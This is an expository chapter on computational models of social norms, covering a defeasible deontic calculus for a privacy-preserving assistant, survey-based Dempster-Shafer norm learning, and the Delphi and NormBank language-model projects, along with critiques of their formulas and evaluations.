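Olson and colleagues developed the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus for this purpose. An inference is defeasible if it holds only until something defeats it. From the fact that an animal is a bird, for example, one may infer that it can fly, unless it turns out to be a penguin. The calculus applies this idea to what a person has said:

1. Store each statement with the time at which the person made it.
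2. Infer the status of related behaviours by deontic inheritance, which takes prohibitions to more specific behaviours and obligations to more general ones.
3. Drop any inference that a later statement by the same person contradicts.

The effect of the third step depends on whether the earlier statement was a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition gains an exception if the person later requires or allows something more specific. An obligation ends completely if the person later makes an incompatible statement about the same behaviour or a more general one.

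Olson's main example has two statements, "Do not cook vegetables" and then "You must help me cook vegetables." The table adds the case of helping to cook peppers, which follows from the same rules.

| Behaviour | After the first statement | After both | After both, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking vegetables | impermissible | obligatory | impermissible |
| Cooking peppers | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
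| Helping to cook vegetables | impermissible | obligatory | impermissible |
| Helping to cook peppers | impermissible | no conclusion | impermissible |
| Helping to cook | no conclusion | obligatory | no conclusion |

After both statements, cooking vegetables is obligatory although cooking peppers is not allowed. These rules are compatible because helping to cook vegetables is one way of cooking them, so a guest can do what the speaker wants by helping, but not by cooking peppers alone. The second statement cancels the ban on helping with peppers without creating a duty to help with them, because someone can comply by helping with carrots.

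If the order is reversed, the ban comes last and covers everything the speaker had asked for, so the request to help no longer applies. Order matters here, unlike in the combined testimony about shoes, because one person's later statement may replace an earlier one.

Other programs often rewrite stored norms when they conflict. They might change the first statement to "Do not cook vegetables unless you are helping", then change it again after the next exception. Long chains of such edits are hard to maintain. The calculus leaves the statements unchanged and uses them to work out what currently applies.

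A later general ban does not always cancel an earlier exception, though. If Karli tells the assistant to share her health conditions with her children, and later tells it not to share her medical records, Olson concludes that it must no longer tell the children. But Karli may well have been thinking only of strangers. A legal maxim for such cases holds that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. For medical records, the stricter reading is still safer, because Karli can correct it if it is wrong but cannot undo a disclosure. If she had told the assistant to alert her children in an emergency, staying silent could do more harm than telling them.

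### Which conflicts are real

Two norms can conflict only if their contexts overlap and their statuses are incompatible. Olson and colleagues classify conflicts by how the two behaviours are related, following Alf Ross, the philosopher who devised the example of the letter.

| Type of conflict | Relation between the behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | "Do not cook" and "You may cook" |
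| Indirect | One includes the other | "Do not cook vegetables" and "You must help me cook vegetables" |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither includes the other | "Do not cook vegetables" and "Helping to cook is optional" |

When norms conflict, designers of multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, commonly give priority to the most recent norm, the most specific one, or the one from the highest authority. Authority can't settle a conflict when all the statements come from one person. Olson and colleagues argue that specificity is a "red herring", which leaves recency as the only rule that resolves real conflicts.

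Given "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping to cook in the morning is optional," a program that prefers specific norms would correctly conclude that helping on Monday morning is optional. But it has no conflict to resolve. The first statement requires some cooking but does not require anyone to help, so the two are compatible in either order. Similarly, "You may cook" does not mean that every kind of cooking is allowed, so if the speaker also forbids cooking vegetables, nothing contradicts the ban and it stands.

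The same reasoning applies to overlapping behaviours. If someone forbids cooking vegetables and makes helping to cook optional, helping to cook vegetables is impermissible whichever statement came first. The text of Olson's dissertation says that intersecting norms never truly conflict, but a summary table in it lists four kinds of intersecting pair as conflicts, three of them decided by the latest statement. The text is more convincing, because if the latest statement decided, the result in the cooking example would depend on the order of the statements.

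### When nothing is established

The calculus can end without a conclusion, as it did for helping with peppers, but SocialBot has to either answer Jan or refuse, so it needs a default. For sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure, which treats whatever the agent can't prove permissible as impermissible. For simple acts such as sitting on a couch, they recommend permissive closure, which treats whatever the agent can't prove impermissible as permissible. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure, so if Karli has said nothing about her preferences, it reveals none of them.

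SocialBot departs from the calculus in a second way. It lets permissions pass to more specific behaviours, so "You may share my preferences" covers every preference and every recipient. Olson admits that this does not follow in standard deontic logic, but considers it reasonably safe because users can add exceptions. An exception can't prevent a disclosure that SocialBot has already made, however. Still, without an assumption like this, a general permission would be almost useless, since each of SocialBot's answers is about a particular preference and goes to a particular person.

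This change makes specificity matter again. If a permission to share medical records covers telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions, then a ban on telling him contradicts it. Under SocialBot's rules, the ban takes precedence whichever instruction came first. A permission stays in force despite a ban on the same act only if it came later and everything it permits falls under the ban.

As a result, a general ban cancels every earlier permission that falls within it, but a general permission does not cancel earlier, narrower bans. If Karli once told SocialBot not to tell Jan that she likes juice, and now says that it may share all her preferences, SocialBot will still refuse to tell Jan about the juice. To lift that ban, Karli would have to give a permission at least as specific. This protects privacy, but a user who has forgotten the ban would not understand why SocialBot still refuses.

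The published rule for permissive closure has a more serious problem. Suppose Karli forbids an agent to share her medical records, and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Her employer then asks about her health. As Olson and colleagues state the rule, a later permission defeats a ban if what it permits falls within the ban, even if the permission does not cover the act in question. So the permission about her husband defeats the ban for her employer too, and by default the agent may tell the employer everything. Requiring that the permission cover the act would repair the rule. SocialBot avoids the problem because it uses prohibitive closure.

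### The test with 1,536 dialogues

Real users would take a long time to produce every kind of conflict, so Olson and Salas-Damian constructed 1,536 dialogues. In each one, a user states two preferences and gives two instructions, and then someone asks about that user's preferences. In one dialogue, Plato says he dislikes juice, forbids SocialBot to tell Socrates, and then allows it. SocialBot answers when Socrates asks about this, but it would refuse to answer Aristotle because Plato never gave permission to tell Aristotle.

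SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 cases. Olson compares this with random guessing among five possible responses, which is an easy standard to beat. A harder comparison would be a program that ignored every instruction, refused whenever it had found a preference, and otherwise replied that it didn't know. That program would be right in 16 of the 20 sample dialogues in an appendix to the dissertation. Six of those 20 ask about pizza, which nobody had mentioned, so they don't test privacy instructions. Still, to get a perfect score, SocialBot had to answer correctly when it was allowed to reveal a preference, which the simpler program could not do.

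The researchers also wrote the expected answers themselves. In another dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. SocialBot is expected to refuse Socrates, but Plato might have meant to make an exception for juice that applied to everyone, including Socrates. The test shows that SocialBot follows the researchers' rules correctly. Checking whether those rules match what people mean would require asking the people who gave the instructions.

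Each dialogue contains only two instructions, fewer than in Karli's story about her medical records. The instructions all concern one kind of act, sharing a preference, and use a small set of English sentence patterns. SocialBot would need more rules to interpret "Keep the juice thing between us", and background knowledge to infer that naming someone's medicine can reveal an illness.

### From one owner to many people

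SocialBot consults the wishes of one owner at a time. That works for a fact such as Karli's taste in drinks, but some information belongs to more than one person. If Karli and Jan attended an event together, and Karli is happy for others to know but Jan isn't, SocialBot has no way to weigh their conflicting wishes.

The community theory combines what several people say, but Olson writes of joining it to the calculus, "I just do not yet know how to do so." One obvious approach would be to apply the calculus to each person's statements and then combine the results, but the calculus treats every statement as fully reliable. If Karli says "You may tell my husband everything" while he is standing next to her, the calculus treats this as her latest wish. The community theory would give the remark a low reliability, which the calculus cannot represent.

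Olson also suggests using a group's beliefs to guess the privacy norms of a new user who belongs to it. This would be risky with the present community theory, which can mistake a narrow majority for a consensus. SocialBot could then reveal a newcomer's preferences even though many members of the group would object. It could instead ask the newcomer, which would take one question.

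## Rules for libraries and other places: learning from survey answers

SocialBot could ask one newcomer about one preference, but a robot that works in a library needs rules that hold for everyone there. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues collected such rules by survey and wrote an algorithm to learn them from the answers in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017). They give the example of a person whose phone rings in a library. The person whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside, because they know several rules and where each one applies.

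### What people allow in eight places

The researchers used photographs of eight places: a library, a boardroom, a restaurant, a public restroom, a beach, a cave, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. In the first experiment, 100 people recruited online each looked at four of the photographs. They had 60 seconds per photograph to type whatever one is allowed to do there. Other participants typed what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do.

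In the second experiment, 360 people saw the photographs, each paired with 14 actions, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you allowed to do this here?" Seven were the actions that people in the first experiment had named most often for that place, and the other seven were frequent answers for other places. As before, each person answered only one kind of question, about permissions, prohibitions or prescriptions.

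People agreed far more when the researchers asked them directly than when they listed permissions themselves. In the first experiment, 84% listed reading as allowed in the library, but only 32% listed using computers. In the second, 99% of the answers about the library's seven most-named permissions were yes. A learner that relies on what people happen to mention, like the visitor to the island, could therefore underestimate agreement, because all the islanders may accept a rule that two thirds of them never mention.

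The permissions also differed a great deal between places. Only five actions appeared on more than one of the eight lists of seven permitted actions. When people judged actions taken from other places, they allowed 43% in the library and 75% on the jogging path.

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues later reported the two experiments in more detail in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (2021), with 119 people in the first experiment instead of 100. Prohibitions were the exception.

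| | Permissions | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules a person named per place | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Top-ten rules that appeared for one place only | 82.5% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to actions named for that place | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| "Yes" to actions named for other places | 65% | 51% | 68% |

The researchers suggest that entering a place makes people think of what they should do there, whereas they think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden act. For example, some beaches need a rule against nudity, but none needs a rule against murder. People were also slower to judge prohibitions. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the first experiment with "forbidden" in place of "not allowed", using 120 people for each kind of question.

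The eight places have little in common, which probably makes the rules look more specific to each place than they are. As the researchers acknowledge, eight kinds of restaurant would presumably share more rules than a cave and a boardroom do.

### A rule with an interval

Sarathy and colleagues write each rule as a place, a deontic status and an action, and attach an interval to it. The lower end is the belief that the rule holds and the upper end is its plausibility. They illustrate the format with invented figures for a library:

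- Being quiet is obligatory: [0.9, 1]
- Talking is forbidden: [0.3, 0.6]
- Talking is obligatory: [0, 0.3]

An interval near 1 means the evidence favours the rule, and an interval near 0 means the evidence counts against it. A wide interval means there is little evidence either way.

The island theory also uses belief and plausibility, but it treats "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible" as competing answers to one question. Here each status has its own interval, so the format lets a learner conclude that talking is both permitted and forbidden. The researchers tested their algorithm only on permissions, so this problem did not arise. But a person who says that reading is allowed in the library has not said whether it is required. To find out, the learner would have to combine answers from people asked about permissions with answers from people asked about prescriptions.

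### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm starts with the interval [0, 1] for every rule and goes through the respondents one at a time. A respondent who judges 14 actions gives one of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations of yes and no. Let d be the set of combinations that fit the respondent's answers, and N the set of combinations in which a particular rule holds. The algorithm first calculates how far d supports N:

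Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N and d) / [Pl(N and d) + Bel(d without N)]

It then takes a weighted average of the old values and the new ones:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, and p₂ determines how much the latest answer counts.

For survey answers, the first two formulas give only three possible pairs of values. A yes makes belief and plausibility both 1, because d then contains no combination outside N, and a no makes them both 0. If the respondent skipped the question, d contains one combination with a yes and one with a no, so belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

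The format also includes each respondent's reliability, but it cancels out in these formulas. A yes with a reliability of 0.3 gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0) = 1, the same as a yes with a reliability of 0.9. To make an unreliable answer count for less, a designer has to lower p₂ for that answer, which the algorithm allows. Sarathy and colleagues treated all their respondents as equally reliable.

Suppose the rule is that talking is permitted in the library, and p₂ is 0.2. (The researchers do not report the weights they used.) Five respondents answer in turn. The fourth has a reliability of 0.3, so the learner reduces p₂ to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for that answer.

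| Answer | Interval | Width | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 1 | 0.50 |
| Yes | [0.20, 1] | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| No | [0.16, 0.80] | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Skipped | [0.13, 0.84] | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Yes, unreliable | [0.18, 0.85] | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Yes | [0.34, 0.88] | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Each reliable answer, yes or no, narrows the interval by a fifth. The skipped question widens it, even though one person's silence doesn't make the earlier answers less informative. Setting p₂ to 0 would be more sensible, since a skipped question would then leave the interval unchanged.

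For their own test, the researchers chose six actions for the library and six for the jogging path, and used answers from 30 people about each place. Running, sitting, walking and washing hands were on both lists. The intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes, and the algorithm learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. This required treating the two places separately, though anyone could have calculated the same shares directly from the answers.

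### Averaging instead of Dempster's rule

Because this algorithm averages, it does not mistake a narrow majority for a consensus, as the island theory can.

The drawback is that confidence grows slowly even when people agree. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, a companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle from the same year, gives the intervals that the algorithm learned for a library and a boardroom. Everyone surveyed said that reading was permitted in the library, yet the interval was [0.63, 1]. Its midpoint, about 0.82, is below Olson and Forbus's threshold of 0.9, so by their standard the learner would draw no conclusion from this unanimous survey.

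The published intervals are nearly all about 0.37 wide, which is what 30 answers would produce if each had a weight of about 0.033. The width therefore depends on the number of answers and the weight the designer chooses, not on how much people disagree. With a weight of 0.033, it would take 48 unanimous answers to reach 0.9.

The algorithm also gives later answers more influence. With a weight of 0.2, a yes followed by a no leads to [0.16, 0.80], while a no followed by a yes leads to [0.20, 0.84]. With 30 answers weighted at 0.033 each, the first has little more than a third of the last one's influence. Olson and Forbus rule out such order effects by axiom. Sarathy and colleagues consider them an advantage, and they would be if an island had dropped its shoe rule last year, because the old answers would gradually lose influence. But in a survey taken all at once, the order of the answers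 is uninformative. Sarathy and colleagues also ran the algorithm repeatedly with the answers in random order and got similar results.

### When the learner is unsure where it is

Every rule in this system depends on the place, so a robot has to recognise the place before it can learn or apply a rule. The companion paper simulates two agents that walk from a library into a boardroom while observing what people do. Survey answers serve as the observations. The first agent always knows where it is, but the second is unsure near the door and counts what it sees there partly towards both places.

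| Rule | Share who said yes | Agent that knows the place | Agent that is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking is permitted in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking is permitted in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking is permitted in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking is permitted in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

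As expected, the second agent mixed up the two places. It estimated that most people allow talking in the library because it had counted some of the boardroom's answers. More worryingly, its intervals are narrower than the first agent's, because it used the answers near the door twice and the algorithm treats more answers as more evidence even if they may belong to another room. In all four rows, the surveyed share lies inside the first agent's interval but outside the second's. A learner that is unsure of its surroundings should end up less certain, so the second agent's intervals fail to reflect its uncertainty.

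The first agent had no answers about drinking in the library, so its interval for that rule stayed at [0, 1]. It did not use the answers about drinking in the boardroom because the algorithm learns the rules for each place from scratch, like the island procedure that accepts only exact matches. The algorithm also has no inheritance rule that would let it apply a rule for public places to a library.

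### "Can you get some noodles?"

Survey questions are direct, but people often make requests indirectly. A polite barista on the island might say "Could you put on your shoes?", which is literally a question about the customer's abilities. A robot that took it literally would miss the normative testimony.

Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, used the same algorithm to learn how people interpret such sentences. The learned rules describe what a speaker probably means in a given situation and don't mark anything as obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

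They too ran two experiments. First, 163 people in the United States read one of 19 sentences about noodles, such as "I could use some noodles", and wrote down everything the speaker might mean. The replies contained 25 different intentions. Then 37 people on a college campus judged five of the sentences in person, because online pilot studies had produced poor data. Each participant imagined two of four situations, which differed in whether the listener was working as a waiter and whether the setting was a restaurant or a friend's house. For each sentence, they selected every interpretation that seemed right from a list of six.

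The results for "Can you get some noodles?", said to a waiter, were as follows:

| What the speaker may mean | Share who selected it | Learned interval |
|---|---|---|
| Get me some noodles | 84% | [0.57, 0.84] |
| I want to order noodles from you | 62% | [0.45, 0.72] |
| Buy me some noodles | 43% | [0.34, 0.61] |
| I am hungry | 43% | [0.31, 0.58] |
| May I have noodles? | 27% | [0.19, 0.46] |
| Cook me some noodles | 27% | [0.02, 0.29] |

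"Buy me some noodles" and "I am hungry" have the same share but different intervals, apparently because people selected them at different points in the sequence. Order can't explain the interval in the last row, since 27% of the answers would have raised the belief above 0.1 even if they had all come first. The interval would fit a share of 2.7%, so the printed 27% probably has a misplaced decimal point.

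Wen and colleagues also varied how much of the situation a rule specifies. A rule could apply everywhere, only to waiters, only in restaurants, or only to waiters in restaurants. With five sentences and six interpretations each, this made 270 candidate rules. The robot would keep the rules whose interval had a midpoint above some threshold. At 0.5 it would keep 115 rules, and at 0.81 only six. Under all six, a sentence such as "Will you get me some noodles?" is a request to fetch them. A low threshold gives the robot more rules, but the robot may then have to ask more often what people mean.

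None of the six rules mentions both the listener's job and the place, and such a rule probably could not have passed. Only 17 to 20 responses bear on each combination of job and place. Judging by the widths of the other intervals, an interval based on so few responses would have its middle at about 0.75 even if everyone agreed. The threshold therefore selects general rules partly because more people answered the questions behind them. Wen and colleagues' study was small and covered one kind of request, and they had not yet tried the rules on a robot.

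### What a survey gains and what it loses

A learner can use a survey to ask about any action, including forbidden acts that nobody performs and acts covered by rules too obvious to state. Each respondent answers each question once, so talkative people can't give the learner extra evidence by repeating themselves, as Karli could. A survey can also collect the views of people who would keep quiet in a café, as the anonymous Saudi surveys did.

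But everyone answers in the same artificial setting, so the learner does not learn how a boss or a disapproving neighbour changes what people say. It would therefore have no reason to discount Demarcus's order in the coffee shop. The algorithm also averages the answers into an interval that does not record who said what, so a robot could not use it to predict what Karli in particular will object to.

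The wording of the question also matters. "Are you allowed to do this here?" is about the rules of a place, and a respondent may report a rule without agreeing with it. To find out what people believe, a learner should therefore ask for their own opinions as well as their guesses about others', as the Saudi surveys did.

Yes-or-no answers also leave out how much people care. In their 2019 paper on what norm-competent machines require, Malle and colleagues point out that English prohibitions range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The algorithm produces the same interval when everyone agrees that an act is mildly rude as when everyone agrees that it is a serious offence.

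A robot in daily use can't hand out questionnaires either. Olson and Forbus cite the 2017 experiments and note that how machines could learn such rules more naturally remained an open question, so they turned to conversation.

### Surveys as a test for language models

More recent studies use surveys to check what language models have already learned from text. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 37 behaviours in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A survey of 555 Americans had collected about 40 ratings for each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, on a scale of appropriateness from 0 to 9. Such a scale can distinguish slightly rude behaviour from outrageous behaviour, which a yes-or-no answer can't.

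The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to predict the average ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and the ratings of every one of the 555 respondents were further off. Three other models from 2025 came closer than at least 98% of the respondents.

This comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the respondents were giving their own opinions. A woman who knew that most people disapproved of dogs on buses, but saw no harm in them herself, would have counted as inaccurate. A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removes this advantage by comparing six language models with 320 people who also had to estimate the averages. The models still did clearly better than the average person.

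Both studies found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Survey respondents gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the respondents had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model's prediction reflected someone reading a novel. Other models made similar errors, so averaging the predictions of several models helps little, and someone still has to survey people.

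Predicting a rating is also easier than acting on a rule. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use everyday norms to work out what someone is referring to. A cook who asks a robot for "the spatula" when clean and dirty ones are nearby presumably wants a clean one, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one.

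The researchers first asked 210 people about 120 such scenes. They kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes, then used a program to generate 9,000 variations of them. Even the strongest models they tested were inconsistent, especially when norms were unstated or conflicting, and sometimes gave different answers to nearly identical scenes.

That inconsistency is a real weakness in a household robot. A model's failure to choose the expected object is weaker evidence of a flaw, because people often didn't choose it either. Even in the 51 selected scenes, people chose only the expected object in 31% to 65% of answers, depending on the norm. They agreed least about what to pick up first from a library floor.

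## Delphi: a language model trained on people's moral judgements

Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an answer about any action a user can put into words, whereas the survey algorithm can answer only about actions that its respondents judged. Delphi replies "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced the model in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and opened it to the public on a website, which received more than four million queries. Their journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi's task as predicting the moral judgements of US participants.

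### Whose judgements Delphi learned

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples from four earlier datasets. (A fifth supplied comparisons between pairs of actions.)

| Source | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
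| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, labelled for offensive content |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, clear-cut scenarios |

There are fewer separate human judgements than training examples, because the researchers made many of the examples by altering others. They changed "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the first and reject the second. They also rewrote actions as questions and varied the punctuation and capital letters.

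Many of the situations came from Reddit. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) notes that three of the five datasets take all or much of their material from a single forum, "Am I the Asshole". Paid crowdworkers then judged the situations. Jiang and colleagues describe the workers as mainly educated, white and American.

Delphi classifies an action as good, discretionary or bad, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". These classes resemble the deontic statuses but don't match them, since labelling helping a friend "good" does not mean that people must do it. To find out whether wearing shoes is obligatory, a user would have to ask about both wearing them and not wearing them. Shoes would be obligatory if Delphi labelled wearing them okay and not wearing them bad, and optional if it labelled both okay.

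Delphi scored 92.8% on examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples to imitate and 82.8% with them, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without them. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Delphi's score is the average of 94.3% for statements it had to accept or reject and 91.2% for descriptions of actions. It comes from asking crowdworkers, three per answer, whether each of 1,000 Delphi answers was plausible. A person may well find both "it's rude" and "it's okay" plausible replies to "ignoring a phone call", so this is an easier test than predicting what that person would have said.

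### How Delphi answers a query

A neural network such as Delphi turns input into output through a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Delphi has about 11 billion of them. In training, the network receives a situation and calculates how probable the recorded judgement is. An automatic procedure then changes the weights slightly to make that judgement more probable. This also affects the answers to other queries, especially those that the network processes in a similar way. After hundreds of thousands of such steps, the weights contain a kind of summary of the judgements, and similar wordings tend to produce similar answers.

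Delphi therefore doesn't look up any statement when it answers. The island procedure selects its evidence by explicit rules, but in Delphi the matching is implicit in the weights. One query from the preprint, with small changes, shows how well this can work:

| Query | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a phone call from my friend | It's rude |
| ... with whom I just had a fight | It's reasonable |
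| ... during the working hours | It's okay |
| ... outside of the working hours | It's rude |
| Ignoring my boss's phone call during the working hours | It's wrong |
| ... if I'm in a meeting | It's okay |
| Ignoring my boss's phone call outside of the working hours | It is ok |

In Delphi's answers, working hours excuse ignoring a friend's call but not a boss's. The phrase "during the working hours" could not produce both answers if its effect were fixed, so Delphi's answer must depend on the combination of the phrase and the caller. The researchers wrote 259 such situations. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction as people's judgements, but it matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases.

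Other changes of wording expose the weakness of the method. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practising drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. It also rated genocide as okay "if it creates jobs", apparently because creating jobs usually appears alongside good actions. According to a Carnegie Council article, Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and rated it as wasteful only at $15 billion.

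In each of these cases, similarity in wording doesn't match the similarity that matters to people. Explicit matching makes mistakes too, but someone can trace them to a particular statement or rule. Nobody can say which of the 1.7 million examples led Delphi to call drumming at 12:30 rude. Delphi also answers when it has no relevant evidence, whereas the island learner, asked about boots when nobody had mentioned them, would report that nothing was established.

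Some of what Delphi learned came from outside the Norm Bank. A smaller version of the model reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data, and the other 99.9% added about six percentage points. The underlying language model had already been trained on a great deal of text, which probably supplied much of what the Norm Bank did not. The preprint offers some support for this. Delphi called kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, although the researchers had not trained it on the customs of either country.

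### What is lost when the judgements are pooled

Suppose someone trained a model like Delphi on the islanders' testimony. Ten islanders have spoken about going barefoot in public, and six called it okay and four called it rude. The training data then contain the same situation ten times, with two different answers. If p is the probability that the model gives to "okay", training normally tries to minimise

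−6 log p − 4 log(1 − p)

This is smallest where 6/p = 4/(1 − p), so p = 0.6. Ideal training would therefore reproduce the share of islanders who hold each view. That is much better than the 0.99 that Dempster's rule gives for the same ten speakers. But a program that prints only its most probable answer would reply "it's okay", as it would if all ten had agreed, so the user would not learn that the islanders disagree, even though the model's probabilities reflect it.

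Even if a designer printed the probabilities, they would not include everything in the island records. The examples in the Norm Bank don't record the speaker, so nobody could learn from the model what Karli thinks, or whether the four who object are all baristas. They also don't record the context of the statement, so an order that Demarcus shouted under pressure would count as much as a remark that Karli made freely. They include the context of the norm only when it is part of the wording.

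Users can add a country to their query, but this changes where the act takes place, not whose opinions the answer reflects. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. With a record of the speakers, the user could have seen that the answer rested mostly on American judgements.

### Opinion presented as a verdict

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, published soon after the preprint, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that Delphi was not the descriptive model its makers claimed. A psychologist who wanted to describe people's morals would survey them and report the results, whereas Delphi prints "it's wrong" about situations that respondents may never have considered. The critics argue that a program that produces moral judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. They add that an average of opinions is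 a poor substitute for ethics, which people work out through debate and dissent, and that nobody can hold a program responsible for its judgements.

They also argue that the judgements are of several kinds. Delphi said "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. It said "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee as a Mormon, which breaks a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend collecting a broad range of judgements by arguing that psychologists have found no coherent boundary between morality and social convention. That argument applies to judgements about talking loudly in a library, but not to advice about allergies, which concerns neither morality nor convention.

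In a revised version of the preprint, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions in many countries since 1981. The survey's organisers report what most people in a country believe without endorsing it, and readers can interpret Delphi's output the same way. Treating the majority's opinion as binding would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they neither give nor accept.

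The comparison shows that a description of moral opinion need not be a prescription, so Talat and colleagues go too far when they treat every model of this kind as normative. But the World Values Survey breaks its results down by country, while Delphi's answer gives no population, date or percentage. A user who reads "it's wrong" sees a verdict rather than a report of opinion. According to the Carnegie Council article, the website added a disclaimer within days of its launch and soon required visitors to tick three boxes before asking a question. A more direct remedy would be for Delphi to answer "most of the crowdworkers would probably call this wrong".

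The researchers' tests mix the two aims. To measure bias, they paired 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed in 1.3% of cases, most often about poor and homeless people, and in only 0.2% when the sentences used "should have the right". This is a sensible test for a model that might influence decisions, but it could be misleading as a test of how well a model describes people's judgements, because a model that accurately predicted the answers of prejudiced annotators would fail.

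The same tension affects a later system, Delphi-Hybrid. It splits a query into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each, adds general rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent overall judgement. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi judges the part about the greater good positively, but the rules and the other parts outweigh it. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on queries chosen to provoke errors and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Unlike Delphi, it lets users inspect the parts and see why it reached an answer. But when a rule overrides a view that the annotators actually held, the answer no longer describes what they believed.

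### NormBank: putting the conditions back

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which is separate from Delphi's Norm Bank, describes situations with specific conditions instead of a loose phrase. It lists 155,000 norms and the conditions for each: the setting, the roles of the people present, their attributes (such as age), what else they are doing, and features of the environment, including the country. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work.

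The researchers reversed the usual procedure by giving annotators in the United States a behaviour and a setting, and asking them to describe circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, an annotator could answer that spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient checking in. The resulting norms have 2.63 conditions on average.

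One of their examples shows a problem with relying on inheritance, the assumption that rules for broad contexts carry over to narrower ones. It is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A learner that always applied inheritance would wrongly conclude from the two permissions that a waiter may drink soda while working.

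NormBank records much of what Delphi's data leave out about a norm's context and who performs the behaviour, but it adds less about who believes the norm. An American annotator can describe what is expected in Cambodia, and the entry will list Cambodia as a condition even if no Cambodian was consulted. Ziems and colleagues report that one annotator considered honouring one's ancestors normal for Cambodians at their New Year, while another, who was probably unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. They published the annotators' answers to surveys of political and moral attitudes alongside the norms, which helps explain such disagreements.

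The labels are also ambiguous. "Expected" can mean required by duty or very likely to happen, and "unexpected" can mean forbidden or merely rare. A customer reciting poetry in a bank is unexpected, but perhaps nobody would mind. For this reason, Olson and Forbus separate how common an action is from how people judge it.

Other people who checked a sample of the entries judged only 55% of the situations correct. They accepted 61% of the situations a version of GPT-3 wrote after seeing a few examples, probably because the model kept to typical cases while the annotators had tried to be inventive. An index with so many conditions is hard to fill reliably, and nobody can fill it completely, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Ziems and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to classify new combinations. The best one was right 75.4% of the time about pairs of settings and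 behaviours it had not seen. For new combinations the matching is implicit again, as in Delphi, but the conditions of the query are still explicit.

### Asking about a named group

Newer studies often name the population in the question. Strimling and colleagues, for instance, told their models that the ratings to predict came from people in the United States. This makes the answer explicitly a prediction about a group, so it avoids much of the objection to Delphi.

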